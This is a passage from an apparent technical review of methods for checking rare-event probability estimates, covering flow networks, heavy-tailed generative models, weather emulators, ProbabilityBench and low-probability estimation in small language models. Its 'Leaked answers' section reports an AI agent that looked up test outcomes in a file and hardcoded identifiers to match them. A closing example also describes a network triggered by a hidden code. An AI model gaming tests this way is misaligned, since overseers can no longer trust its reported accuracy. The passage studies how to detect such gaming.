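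A focused check can also be faster, since a broad prior often generates implausible worlds that are hard to analyze. For a model of hare and lynx populations, 500 simulations based on the observed data took 2.5 hours, while 250 from the prior took 6.5 hours. The simulations from the prior also showed signs of a problem that did not affect inference from the real data.

This method can still miss a hypothesis that the algorithm always excludes. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that biased inference would remain consistent as data are added, but an algorithm that rules out common causes from the start and otherwise follows Bayes' rule does remain consistent. Its posterior contains only plants without a common cause, so the tester simulates only those plants, and the algorithm analyzes them correctly. A check based on the full prior could expose the omission if it simulated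 enough plants with a common cause.

Other checks train a classifier to look for errors near a particular observation. The software library *GenSBI* (2026) includes one because checks averaged over the prior cannot guarantee a correct answer for any specific observation. But according to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), these local checks can introduce their own errors if the classifier is poorly trained, and they also need simulations drawn from the prior. If those simulations contain almost no dangerous worlds, the classifier has little to learn from.

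### Flow networks and small causal graphs

Bengio and colleagues cite work on generative flow networks as evidence that neural networks could approximate the posteriors a guardrail needs. These networks learn to build objects step by step, so that they generate each possible object with a probability proportional to a given score.

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022), the objects are causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The network starts with no arrows, and at each step either adds one or stops. The score of a graph $G$ is

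$$R(G) = P(G)\,P(D \mid G),$$

its prior probability times the probability of the data under it. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the posterior, so a perfectly trained network samples graphs with their posterior probabilities.

With two variables, A and B, there are three possible graphs. Suppose the scores are 2 for no arrow, 3 for A → B and 5 for B → A. The network should then stop immediately 20% of the time, and add the first arrow 30% of the time and the second 50%. Training compares each graph $G$ with a graph $G'$ that has one more arrow, and reduces the loss

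$$\left[\log \frac{R(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')\,P(\text{stop} \mid G)}{R(G)\,P(G' \mid G)\,P(\text{stop} \mid G')}\right]^2,$$

where $P_B(G \mid G')$ is the probability of returning to $G$ when removing an arrow from $G'$. For A → B, the fraction is $(3 \times 1 \times 0.2)/(2 \times 0.3 \times 1) = 1$, so the loss is zero. The calculation needs only the ratio of two scores, and never the sum over all graphs.

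That sum is manageable for five variables, which have 29,281 possible graphs. For each of 20 random five-variable networks, the 2022 study generated 100 observations and calculated the exact posterior by listing every graph. The learned probabilities of features such as an arrow between two variables, or a path from one to another, correlated strongly with the exact ones. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extended the test to the strengths of the causal effects. On 20 datasets, its flow network approximated the exact posterior significantly better than the other methods tested.

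Neither result shows that a flow network would estimate a rare harm correctly. High-probability features dominate a correlation, so a sampler could assign zero probability to every feature whose true probability is below 0.1% and still achieve a high correlation. Comparing the full distributions can also miss this kind of error. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of hypotheses. If this distance is $\varepsilon$, their average harm probabilities can differ by as much as $\varepsilon$. In the software update example, a sampler that drops the dangerous explanation has a total variation distance of 0.001 from the exact posterior, but its estimate of the probability of disaster is too low by a factor of eleven.

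A tester could check this directly by assigning each of the 29,281 graphs a probability of harm that is high only for a few implausible graphs. The tester would then compare the flow network's average probability of harm with the exact average.

The 2022 study had less encouraging results on a larger graph, using measurements of 11 proteins in human cells. It scored how well each method's arrow probabilities separated the arrows in a reference graph from the other possible arrows, with 1 as a perfect score. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the flow network 0.700 and an older sampling method 0.665. Comparisons with an exact posterior soon become impossible as graphs grow. Ten variables allow about $4 \times 10^{18}$ graphs. Exact methods use shortcuts to avoid listing every graph, but Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling*, put the limit for these methods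 at about twenty variables.

A flow network can look accurate and still have small errors. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) compared such a network with an exact distribution and found the differences "largely imperceptible at a glance". But on one measure of distance between distributions, the network's average result fell within the range expected from exact sampling in only 8% of cases.

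### Hypotheses that a sampler never visits

A flow network learns from the objects it visits, so it may miss a separate cluster of good hypotheses, known as a mode. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) shows this with a chain of states in which only the first and last have high scores. The untrained network has a 50% chance of stopping at each state, so its chance of reaching the end of an $N$-step chain is $0.5^N$, or about one in a million for 20 steps. If it never reaches the end, its training data don't include the second mode.

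Newer training methods find more modes but still miss some. On a benchmark with 36 known modes, the methods in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) found 24 or 25, compared with 16 for three earlier methods. The number missed is known only because the benchmark's designers placed the modes themselves.

Outside such benchmarks, common checks can overlook a missing mode. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) warns that the average score of the sampled objects can be high even if a network samples only from the best mode. *GFlowState* (2026) describes another check, which measures how well a network's probabilities match the scores on a reference set of objects. This check can reveal a missing mode only if the reference set includes objects from that mode.

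A third check, the effective sample size, uses the ratio of each sampled object's target probability to the probability that the sampler gave it. A sampler gets a perfect score of 1 if this ratio is the same for every sampled object. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, built a target with eight clusters and a sampler that reproduced only one of them. The ratio was nearly constant within that cluster, so the sampler scored about 0.99 even though it missed 87% of the target's probability.

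Xu proposes a check that searches for peaks in the target independently of the sampler, starting from many random points. It estimates the probability around each peak and compares this with the share of samples that land there. A second test flags results that may be unreliable, for instance because a longer search keeps finding new peaks. Xu tried the check on 60 combinations of target, search length and random seed with known exact answers. Sixteen passed the second test, and in 15 of those the estimate of the probability the sampler missed was within 0.01 of the truth.

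That precision is enough to detect that most of a distribution is missing, but not that a small, dangerous part is missing. In one test with nothing missing, the check estimated a missing probability of 0.006 even with 1,024 searches, which is six times the posterior probability of the dangerous explanation in the software update example.

Xu also proves that no method using a finite number of evaluations can guarantee that it has found every peak, because a peak may lie far from every point evaluated. If one search in a million would reach a peak, 1,024 searches have a 99.9% chance of missing it, and the reliability test would not detect the omission.

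## Generative models trained on a known distribution

Many neural networks learn a distribution directly from samples, without weighing separate explanations of how the world works. A language model learns which texts are likely, and a learned weather model does the same for weather. A tester can train such a model on samples from a known distribution and then compare the model's probabilities with the true ones.

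### An artificial language

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by using one language model to define a language for others to learn. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language. The model writes one token at a time, so the true probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities:

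$$p_L(x) = \prod_i p_L(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

In this language, "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. A longer sentence about fisheries and a financial crisis has a probability of about $10^{-18}$.

LeBrun and colleagues then trained new GPT-2 models and a new LSTM, an older type of network, on a million sentences from the language and tested them on 500,000 fresh ones. Both types gave most test sentences too low a probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences.

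Some shortfall is unavoidable. If $p_M$ is the new network's probability, the average of $\ln(p_M/p_L)$ over sentences drawn from the language is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is negative for any imperfect model. This does not explain why the error grows for rarer sentences. Rare sentences tend to be long, so small errors on each token accumulate, but LeBrun and colleagues found that the errors on long sentences were larger than accumulation alone would produce.

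The paper plots the errors without listing their sizes, but its perplexity figures imply a rough minimum. Perplexity is the inverse of a model's typical probability per token. The medium GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 25.4 after training on a million sentences and 21.6 after training on 30 million, so its typical token probability rose by about 18%. Over a 20-token sentence, that compounds to a factor of about 26. Since no model can do better on average than the true distribution, the model trained on a million sentences typically gave such a sentence a probability that was too low by at least that factor.

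Adding data reduced the errors less and less, and by 30 million sentences they had nearly stopped shrinking, though the networks still underestimated the probabilities of rare sentences. But the error on sentences in a fixed training set fell almost to zero after about five passes, so testing only on those sentences would have made the model look nearly perfect.

The network had assigned the missing probability to nonsensical strings. LeBrun and colleagues damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, up to 30 times each. The network's probabilities were about right for lightly damaged sentences, but too high for badly damaged ones and for most random strings of tokens.

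A catastrophe usually corresponds to many possible sequences, so these results do not show whether a model overestimates or underestimates its total probability. A model might underestimate the probability of each realistic way for a plant to flood and still overestimate the overall probability of a flood, because it assigns too much probability to impossible ways.

The test was also easier than learning English, because the GPT-2 networks had the same design as the model that defined the language. But they all had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models, so the size of their errors is mainly of historical interest.

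### Tails that a network cannot produce

Some errors come from a network's design, and more data cannot remove them. Many generative models start with noise drawn from a bell curve and use a learned function $T$ to turn it into an output. In one such design, the normalizing flow, $T$ is reversible, so researchers can calculate the probability density of any output.

Suppose the slope of $T$ never exceeds some number $M$, so that changing the noise by 1 changes the output by at most $M$. For the output to exceed a high level $x$, the noise $Z$ must then be at least $(x - T(0))/M$ away from zero. This gives

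$$P(T(Z) > x) \le P\!\left(|Z| > \frac{x - T(0)}{M}\right).$$

For large $x$, the right side shrinks roughly like $e^{-x^2/2M^2}$. If the true distribution has a power-law tail, its tail probability shrinks only like $x^{-\nu}$, where a smaller $\nu$ means a heavier tail. So for any $M$, the model's tail probability falls far below the true one once $x$ is large enough.

For example, a Student's t distribution with $\nu = 2$ exceeds 707 with a probability of one in a million, and 7,071 with a probability of one in a hundred million. Suppose a network matches this distribution exactly up to 707 and has a constant slope beyond that point. Its output then exceeds 7,071 with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$, which is roughly 400 million times too low.

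Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that any function with bounded slope turns light-tailed noise into light-tailed output. They also showed that this limit applies to several popular normalizing flows as implemented. Some of the original designs contain an exponential that can produce heavy tails, but it made training on heavy-tailed data unstable, so implementations use bounded functions instead.

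They demonstrated the failure with 10,000 draws from a two-dimensional t distribution with $\nu = 2$. Their measure of tail heaviness was 0.81 for the true distribution and 0.15 for the noise. The trained flow also scored 0.15, whether it had two, three or five layers of transformations. Yet its average log-likelihood on test data differed from that of the true distribution by just 0.13, so a tester who checked only this average could easily have missed the problem.

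Under the theorem, a network can still fit the tail well within the range of its data, because $M$ can be large. The theorem does not apply to language models, which assign probabilities directly to tokens.

### Networks built for heavy tails

To fix this, Jaini and colleagues started with noise from a t distribution and let training adjust how heavy its tail is. In the same test, the new flow's tail measure was 0.80, almost exactly the correct value.

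Hickling and Prangle (2024) found in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* that neural networks train poorly on extreme inputs. They trained simple networks on 100 input variables to predict an output equal to one of those variables plus a little noise. The best achievable mean squared error was 1, and the networks came close to this when the inputs were nearly normal. With very heavy-tailed inputs ($\nu = 1$), the median error was 336 for one type of network and about 100,000 for another.

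Hickling and Prangle therefore kept the bell-curve noise and created the heavy tail in a final layer:

$$R(z) = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{s}{\lambda}\left[\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{|z|}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{-\lambda} - 1\right].$$

Here $z$ is the output of the earlier layers and $s$ is its sign. The erfc term is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve lands farther from zero than $z$ does. The parameters $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ set the location, scale and tail heaviness. With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a value of $z$ with an erfc term of one in a million becomes about 2,000 in size, and one with a term of one in a hundred million becomes about 20,000, so the output follows a power law.

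They compared the designs on 5,000 observations from known distributions. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per variable for distributions with 50 variables, where lower is better:

| Design | $\nu = 0.5$ | $\nu = 1$ | $\nu = 2$ | $\nu = 30$ (nearly normal) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bell-curve noise | Failed | Failed | 2.02 | 1.47 |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 7.49 | 2.65 | 1.99 | 1.47 |
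| Heavy-tailed final layer | 3.68 | 2.54 | 1.98 | 1.47 |

"Failed" means training did not converge in at least one of ten repeats. Both heavy-tailed designs had to learn from the data how heavy the tails were. The final layer has a clear advantage for the heaviest tails, but these scores average over all the data, so they do not show whether the model would estimate a one-in-a-million probability correctly.

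Other types of generative model have similar trouble. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) describes two remedies for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to produce data that a second network can't distinguish from real data. One uses heavy-tailed noise, and the other estimates the heaviness of the tail from the data and builds it into the generator. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that standard diffusion models, which turn noise into data through many small steps, also fail to capture heavy tails. In its tests on weather data, versions with t-distributed noise did better. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) suggests that better estimation and a better starting point might make it unnecessary to change the noise.

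Directly testing a generative model's tail probabilities requires the true values. *Self-Regulating Annealing in Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a million training samples from a t distribution with $\nu = 3$ and compares the extreme-tail probabilities of four samplers with the exact values.

A heavier tail helps with events like the dam overflowing, but not with a hidden common cause that never appeared in the data.

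### ProbabilityBench

Language models can also state a probability when asked. In October 2026, Dai and colleagues tested such answers with ProbabilityBench, whose three synthetic worlds cover peer review of scientific papers, company defaults and leaks by an AI worker.

In the first two worlds, a fixed rule determines the outcome from eight factors, such as a company's cash reserves, along with some background facts and a hidden random adjustment. The model reads a short memo that describes some of the factors and omits others. It also contains irrelevant details, such as the number of employees. Because of the missing information, the same memo can describe a company that will default and one that won't. If $z$ is a complete hidden state, the exact probability of default given a memo is

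$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{memo}) = \frac{\sum_{z \text{ fits memo and defaults}} P(z)}{\sum_{z \text{ fits memo}} P(z)}.$$

The default world has 393,660 hidden states, few enough for a computer to enumerate. Memos follow fixed templates, so their wording carries no information beyond the facts they describe.

The third world has too many possible memos to enumerate, but a simple formula gives the probability of a leak. An AI worker gives each report a random 16-letter identifier, and half the time it secretly replaces one letter with a confidential one. The type of report determines which position is replaced. Suppose an auditor knows only that the confidential letter is one of four, and the letter in the relevant position matches one of them. A match is certain if the worker leaked the letter and has a 4/26 chance otherwise, so the probability of a leak is $1/(1 + 4/26)$, or about 87%.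 If the letter is not among the four, the probability is zero. The memo does not include the rule about positions, so a model has to infer it from examples.

Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes, then asked for probabilities on new memos. Eight were decision models, which are built to return probabilities directly, and eight were ordinary language models. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the other two worlds, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The decision models were often better value, accounting for ten of the 14 cases across the three worlds in which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate.

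More examples did not always help. On peer review, going from zero to 50 examples reduced the divergence of a decision model called Jev from 0.248 to 0.203 but increased that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna's divergence with 50 examples was higher than the roughly 0.36 that a forecaster would get by ignoring the memos and always giving the overall acceptance rate of 24%.

ProbabilityBench tests probability estimation, but not for rare events. The overall rates are 24% for acceptance, 21% for default and 50% for leaks. Dai and colleagues, like Potash, set a floor for scoring, in their case one in a thousand. A tester could make defaults much rarer by changing the rule, and enumeration would still give exact probabilities. But 25 examples would then almost never include a default, and the models would have to estimate its probability from other information.

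### Leaked answers

A synthetic world is a fair test only if the answers stay hidden. Dai and colleagues studied what happens when an AI agent can see them. They asked the agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, to write a program to predict outcomes from 50 examples. In some trials they also gave it a file with the test memos and their outcomes, and told it to maximize accuracy on that test.

Many of the resulting programs scored 100%. In one trial on company defaults, the program looked up each memo in the file. When Dai and colleagues removed the file, its accuracy fell to 83.8%. In a trial on leaks, the agent found the correct rule but added a list of 11 identifiers that contained the confidential letter by chance. Each of those memos implied a 96% probability of a leak, but the program classified all 11 as innocent to match the test outcomes. Removing the file did not affect this program because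 the answers were in its code.

Dai and colleagues detected the problem in both cases by using the exact probabilities to calculate how often each program would be right if they drew new outcomes for the same memos. The program with the list would be right 96.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the best possible answers. These trials show how to detect leaked answers, but not how often agents would seek them out, because the instructions encouraged them to use the file.

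A perfect score is much weaker evidence of a leak when the event is rare, because a program that always answers "no" will usually score 100% without one.

Leaks can also happen by accident. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built a system of AI agents called Albert and put it in five virtual worlds with invented laws of nature. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) report in *An AI Scientist Benchmark* that when logs from earlier attempts were visible, some agents read them instead of relying on new experiments. One attempt could then benefit from another's discoveries, which made comparisons between models unreliable. ARIA then isolated the attempts from one another and restricted the system's memory. It also keeps the details of its worlds secret so they don't end up in future models' training data.

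Rowstron and Chadha do not regard the agents' behavior as cheating, because old logs are relevant evidence. They conclude that testers should expect agents to look for shortcuts and should record which experiment each observation came from. A catastrophe test needs the same precautions, because an agent that found the world's source code could calculate the true probability without learning anything from the data.

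### Learned weather and climate models

Weather is a more realistic setting for these tests. A weather or climate emulator is a neural network that learns from past weather or from a physics-based simulator and can generate new weather much faster than the simulator. Researchers can test it on rare events by withholding the most extreme cases from its training data.

The results of such tests differ. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), an earlier study trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones and found that it could not forecast Category 5 storms. The paper tests its own model, StormGen, on severe rainstorms withheld from training. StormGen generated 32 versions of each storm from the storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. Many versions were more extreme than the cutoff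 for the training data, and some approached the longest and most intense of the withheld storms.

StormGen can therefore generate storms beyond its training data, at least when set to produce an extreme one, but the test does not show whether it would generate them at the right rate. The paper notes that its severity classes are shares of the storms in a catalog, not annual probabilities.

Weather emulators can also perform well on average but poorly on extremes. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compared six emulators with three physics-based systems on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. The emulators did better on several standard measures but generally correctly forecast fewer episodes of extreme heat than IFS, a leading physics-based system. Many produced overly smooth maps that missed the peaks.

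*Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) reports that an emulator's extreme values were mostly within 10% of those from the simulator it imitates. The comparison used monthly averages, which are less extreme than daily values and therefore easier to match.

A 10% error in an extreme value can mean a much larger error in its probability. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve around zero, and an emulator makes every value 10% too small. If the true quantity has a one-in-a-million probability of exceeding some level, the emulator's probability of exceeding that level is about 16 times too low.

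An emulator can also serve as the synthetic world for testing a statistical method. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) used ACE2, an emulator trained on a reconstruction of global weather since 1940, to generate 10,560 years of daily weather for the contiguous United States. It then used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions, to estimate how much rain would fall at each location on a once-in-1,000-years or once-in-10,000-years day. It compared these estimates with the values in the emulated weather.

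Fitting a curve to the highest day of each year, the most common approach in practice, gave rainfall estimates that were much too high, especially in the wettest places. Fitting only the 499 wettest days in the whole run matched the emulated values closely. Both methods worked for temperature. The comparison is weaker for once-in-10,000-years events because 10,560 years contain only about one such event per location.

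This tests the statistical formulas but not the emulator. ACE2 generated rain and heat beyond the records in its source data, but Paciorek and Cooley did not test whether it does so at realistic rates. At 56% of locations, the fitted curves implied an upper limit on daily rainfall, whereas earlier analyses generally found heavy tails with no limit. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that those analyses may have included too many moderately wet days, which would make the tail look heavier than it is. But they warn that the emulator's tail may instead be lighter than the real one, in which case its estimates of the worst floods would be too low.

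Researchers can also use an emulator without relying on the probabilities it assigns to rare events. In *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), an emulator helps steer a physics-based climate simulator toward rare heat waves. If the emulator's forecasts are poor, the search becomes less efficient and the estimate noisier, but the simulator's physics still produces the heat waves.

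## Estimating rare outputs of a network that is fully known

A learned emulator may misrepresent the world it was trained on. This problem disappears if the world is itself a neural network whose weights the researcher knows and whose input distribution the researcher specified. The researcher then has no emulator to train and only needs to compute how often the network produces a chosen output.

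Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, studied this task in 2024 using three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each model takes a string of tokens and outputs the token with the highest score, so all the randomness comes from the input. They defined eight input distributions, each of which draws its tokens independently. One produces hexadecimal characters, another produces Spanish tokens, and a third produces capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed" or "She screamed". One possible event is that the four-layer model, given a random string of Spanish tokens, outputs one particular token from its vocabulary of 48,262.

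The events had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The reference values came from 4.3 billion runs of the model, but each method could run it only about 65,536 ($2^{16}$) times, which is usually too few for plain sampling to produce the event even once.

### Searching for inputs

Two of the four methods that Wu and Hilton compared use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution that makes the event more common, then reweight the results. If an input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ under the stated distribution and $q(x)$ under the new one, the probability that the model $M$ outputs the target token $t$ is

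$$P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{M(x) = t\}\right].$$

For example, suppose the model outputs the target only if the input starts with a certain token, which happens once in a million inputs. If the new distribution puts that token first in one input out of ten, each occurrence of the event gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$. A thousand runs will contain about 100 occurrences, and their total weight divided by 1,000 is about $10^{-6}$, the right answer.

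The hard part is finding a good new distribution. There are two methods. ITGIS still draws tokens independently but favors those that tend to raise the target's score. It can miss combinations of tokens. For example, if the score is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token raises the score by itself. MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give the target a high score.

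Both methods return zero unless they find at least one input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output is 256 random-looking bits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

### Extrapolating from activations

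The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, record its internal activations or token scores, and extrapolate to more extreme values. The simpler one, GLD, measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input. It then uses a bell curve to estimate how often that gap would shrink to zero.

The more elaborate one, QLD, splits each activation vector just before the output into two parts, the first along a direction that is important for the target and the second containing everything else. It then pairs the first part from every run with the second part from every run, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD uses a shortcut to count how many of these would produce the target without checking them individually.

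The benefit depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. Wu and Hilton analyze the case where the parts are independent and normally distributed. For an event with probability $10^{-8}$, their formulas imply that QLD needs about 10,000 runs if the parts contribute equally and 28,000 if one counts twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, QLD needs 100 million runs, the same as plain sampling.

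QLD also assumes that the two parts are independent, although its construction ensures only that they are uncorrelated. With far more than 65,536 runs, its accuracy improved but then leveled off, and it remained less accurate than the search methods. An uneven split should stop mattering with enough runs, so Wu and Hilton attribute the plateau to the independence assumption. Multiplying the failure rates in the three-safeguard world causes the same kind of error, which more data does not fix either.

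The table gives each method's average Itakura-Saito loss across the eight distributions, where lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (search) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (search) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Search did better than extrapolation, and the random walk (MHIS) did best on the two larger models. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. But even the best result for the four-layer model, a loss of 1.48, is equivalent to an estimate 11 times too high or almost four times too low. The loss also varied widely with the type of input. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for strings in the style of "A for American R for Return" and 2.08 for hexadecimal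 characters. The best constant estimate had a loss of 2.48 for the hexadecimal characters.

### Splitting one rare event into many common ones

These losses include the correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without it in July 2026 and added a method based on multilevel splitting. To estimate the chance of reaching a very high score, splitting multiplies the chances of reaching a series of intermediate scores, each given that the one before was reached. It works as follows:

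1. Take 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and score each by the target token's score minus that of its strongest rival. The event happens when this difference reaches zero.
2. Set a threshold that about 40% of the activations pass. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each activation through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.
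4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares that passed in each round.

Each round requires only a fairly common event, so the method doesn't depend on sampling a rare one in a single step. With a pass rate of 40% per round, an event with probability $10^{-5}$ takes about 13 rounds, and one with probability $10^{-9}$ takes about 23.

The random steps follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so the method still extrapolates. Its accuracy can depend heavily on the tails of that distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 target tokens on the hexadecimal inputs, where the method had the most trouble. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With a t distribution with $\nu = 5$, their default, only one was, and with the heavier tails of $\nu = 3$, none were. On two other input distributions, the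 choice made little difference. The steps can also lead to activations that no real text would produce.

The next table shows average Shifted-Power Bregman losses at $\alpha = 1.5$, the symmetric setting, and at $\alpha = 2$, which penalizes underestimates more heavily.

| Method | 1 layer, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2 layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 4 layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 1 layer, $\alpha = 2$ | 2 layers, $\alpha = 2$ | 4 layers, $\alpha = 2$ |
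|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The search methods, which led in Wu and Hilton's comparison, now rank last. They often returned zero for the rarest events, and without the correction those zeros incur a very large penalty. At $\alpha = 2$, a single zero for a one-in-a-million event adds almost 12,000 to an average over 256 events. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in QLD's code, which improved its results. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the same routine but did not expect them to matter.

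The choice between splitting and QLD depends on which errors are worse. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, so it rarely gets the heaviest penalties at $\alpha = 2$. Splitting is more accurate overall, but its estimates are sometimes far too low. Its lead at $\alpha = 1.5$ is less secure than it appears in the table, because splitting no longer beat QLD consistently when Parulekar and Liu removed events with fewer than 20 occurrences in the reference runs. Splitting still led on all three models for events with 50 to 200 occurrences, or probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million.

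Splitting also used much more computation. On the two-layer model it took almost seven minutes per target token, compared with about one minute for ITGIS, two for MHIS and 1.3 seconds for QLD.

Repeating an estimate is a poor check on its accuracy, because a method could give nearly the same wrong answer every time. Parulekar and Liu ran splitting and QLD five times on each of 264 targets, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in error.

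### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that for any network, some method that is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure can use it to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same computing power.

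Multiplying the probabilities of independent conditions can reduce the number of runs needed, as in the Center's earlier example of a detector with twenty directions. If a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs instead of $10^{18}$. The conditions may not be independent, but the Center argues that any dependence large enough to matter must have a cause in the network's structure, which a good explanation would include. Finding such explanations for trained networks is the main unsolved part of the program.

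Networks with random weights avoid this difficulty because they have no structure from training to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a simple function to the results. The inputs follow independent bell curves. The method calculates how each layer changes their distribution, without running any inputs through the network.

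For example, if $z$ follows a standard bell curve and a layer replaces negative values with zero, the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. This average comes from a formula, without sampling $z$. For a whole layer, the method tracks the averages, the covariances and, if needed, higher-order cumulants, which measure how the joint distribution differs from a bell curve. It updates these layer by layer until it reaches the output.

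Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of width $n$, their method can reach a given small average error with about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers wide networks of fixed depth whose layers apply polynomial functions. They also ran experiments on networks with a non-polynomial function, width 256 and four hidden layers. With the same computation, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times lower than sampling.

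They also tested their method on rare events, which they defined as a value inside the network exceeding 3. They compared it with random sampling using 5,695 samples, which takes a similar amount of computation. Sampling at that size becomes worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. The new method's typical error was still under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, or about two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

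The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any method of this kind can match sampling in very deep random networks. Their guarantees do not cover trained networks.

### Very small trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how quickly training makes the problem harder. The collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a list of two numbers, a network with 10 parameters gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

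The researchers derived that error rate from the weights. The network compares its inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ by computing $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ change from one region of the plane to another. In the regions where mistakes can happen, the coefficients are almost equal, differing by about one part in $2^{11}$. The network therefore switches its answer slightly to one side of the line $x_0 = x_1$, and it is wrong only in the two thin wedges between that line and its own boundary. Together the wedges span an angle of about $2^{-11}$ radians. Since the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, the error rate is

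$$\frac{2^{-11}}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. Its result closely matches the measured rate, and using the exact coefficients would make it as precise as the computer's arithmetic allows.

The researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling on a network with 32 parameters and lists of three numbers by exploiting approximate symmetries. For a network with 432 parameters and lists of ten numbers, they worked out what several neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. They published the problem as a challenge. The larger network is wrong 4.7% of the time, so the difficulty does not come from its errors being rare. The successes on random and tiny networks are therefore weak evidence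 that the approach will work on a language model with billions of parameters.

### Dependence on the input distribution

Even an exact answer applies only to the stated input distribution. Suppose a network misbehaves exactly when its input contains a certain code. If one in a billion random strings contains the code, the probability of misbehavior on random strings is one in a billion. If an attacker learns the code and puts it in every message, the network misbehaves every time. For a distribution that never produces the code, the probability is zero.

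Researchers have so far studied inputs that differ greatly from those in real use. Tokens drawn independently from Spanish text don't form Spanish sentences. The events are also artificial. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. Harmful behavior is more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

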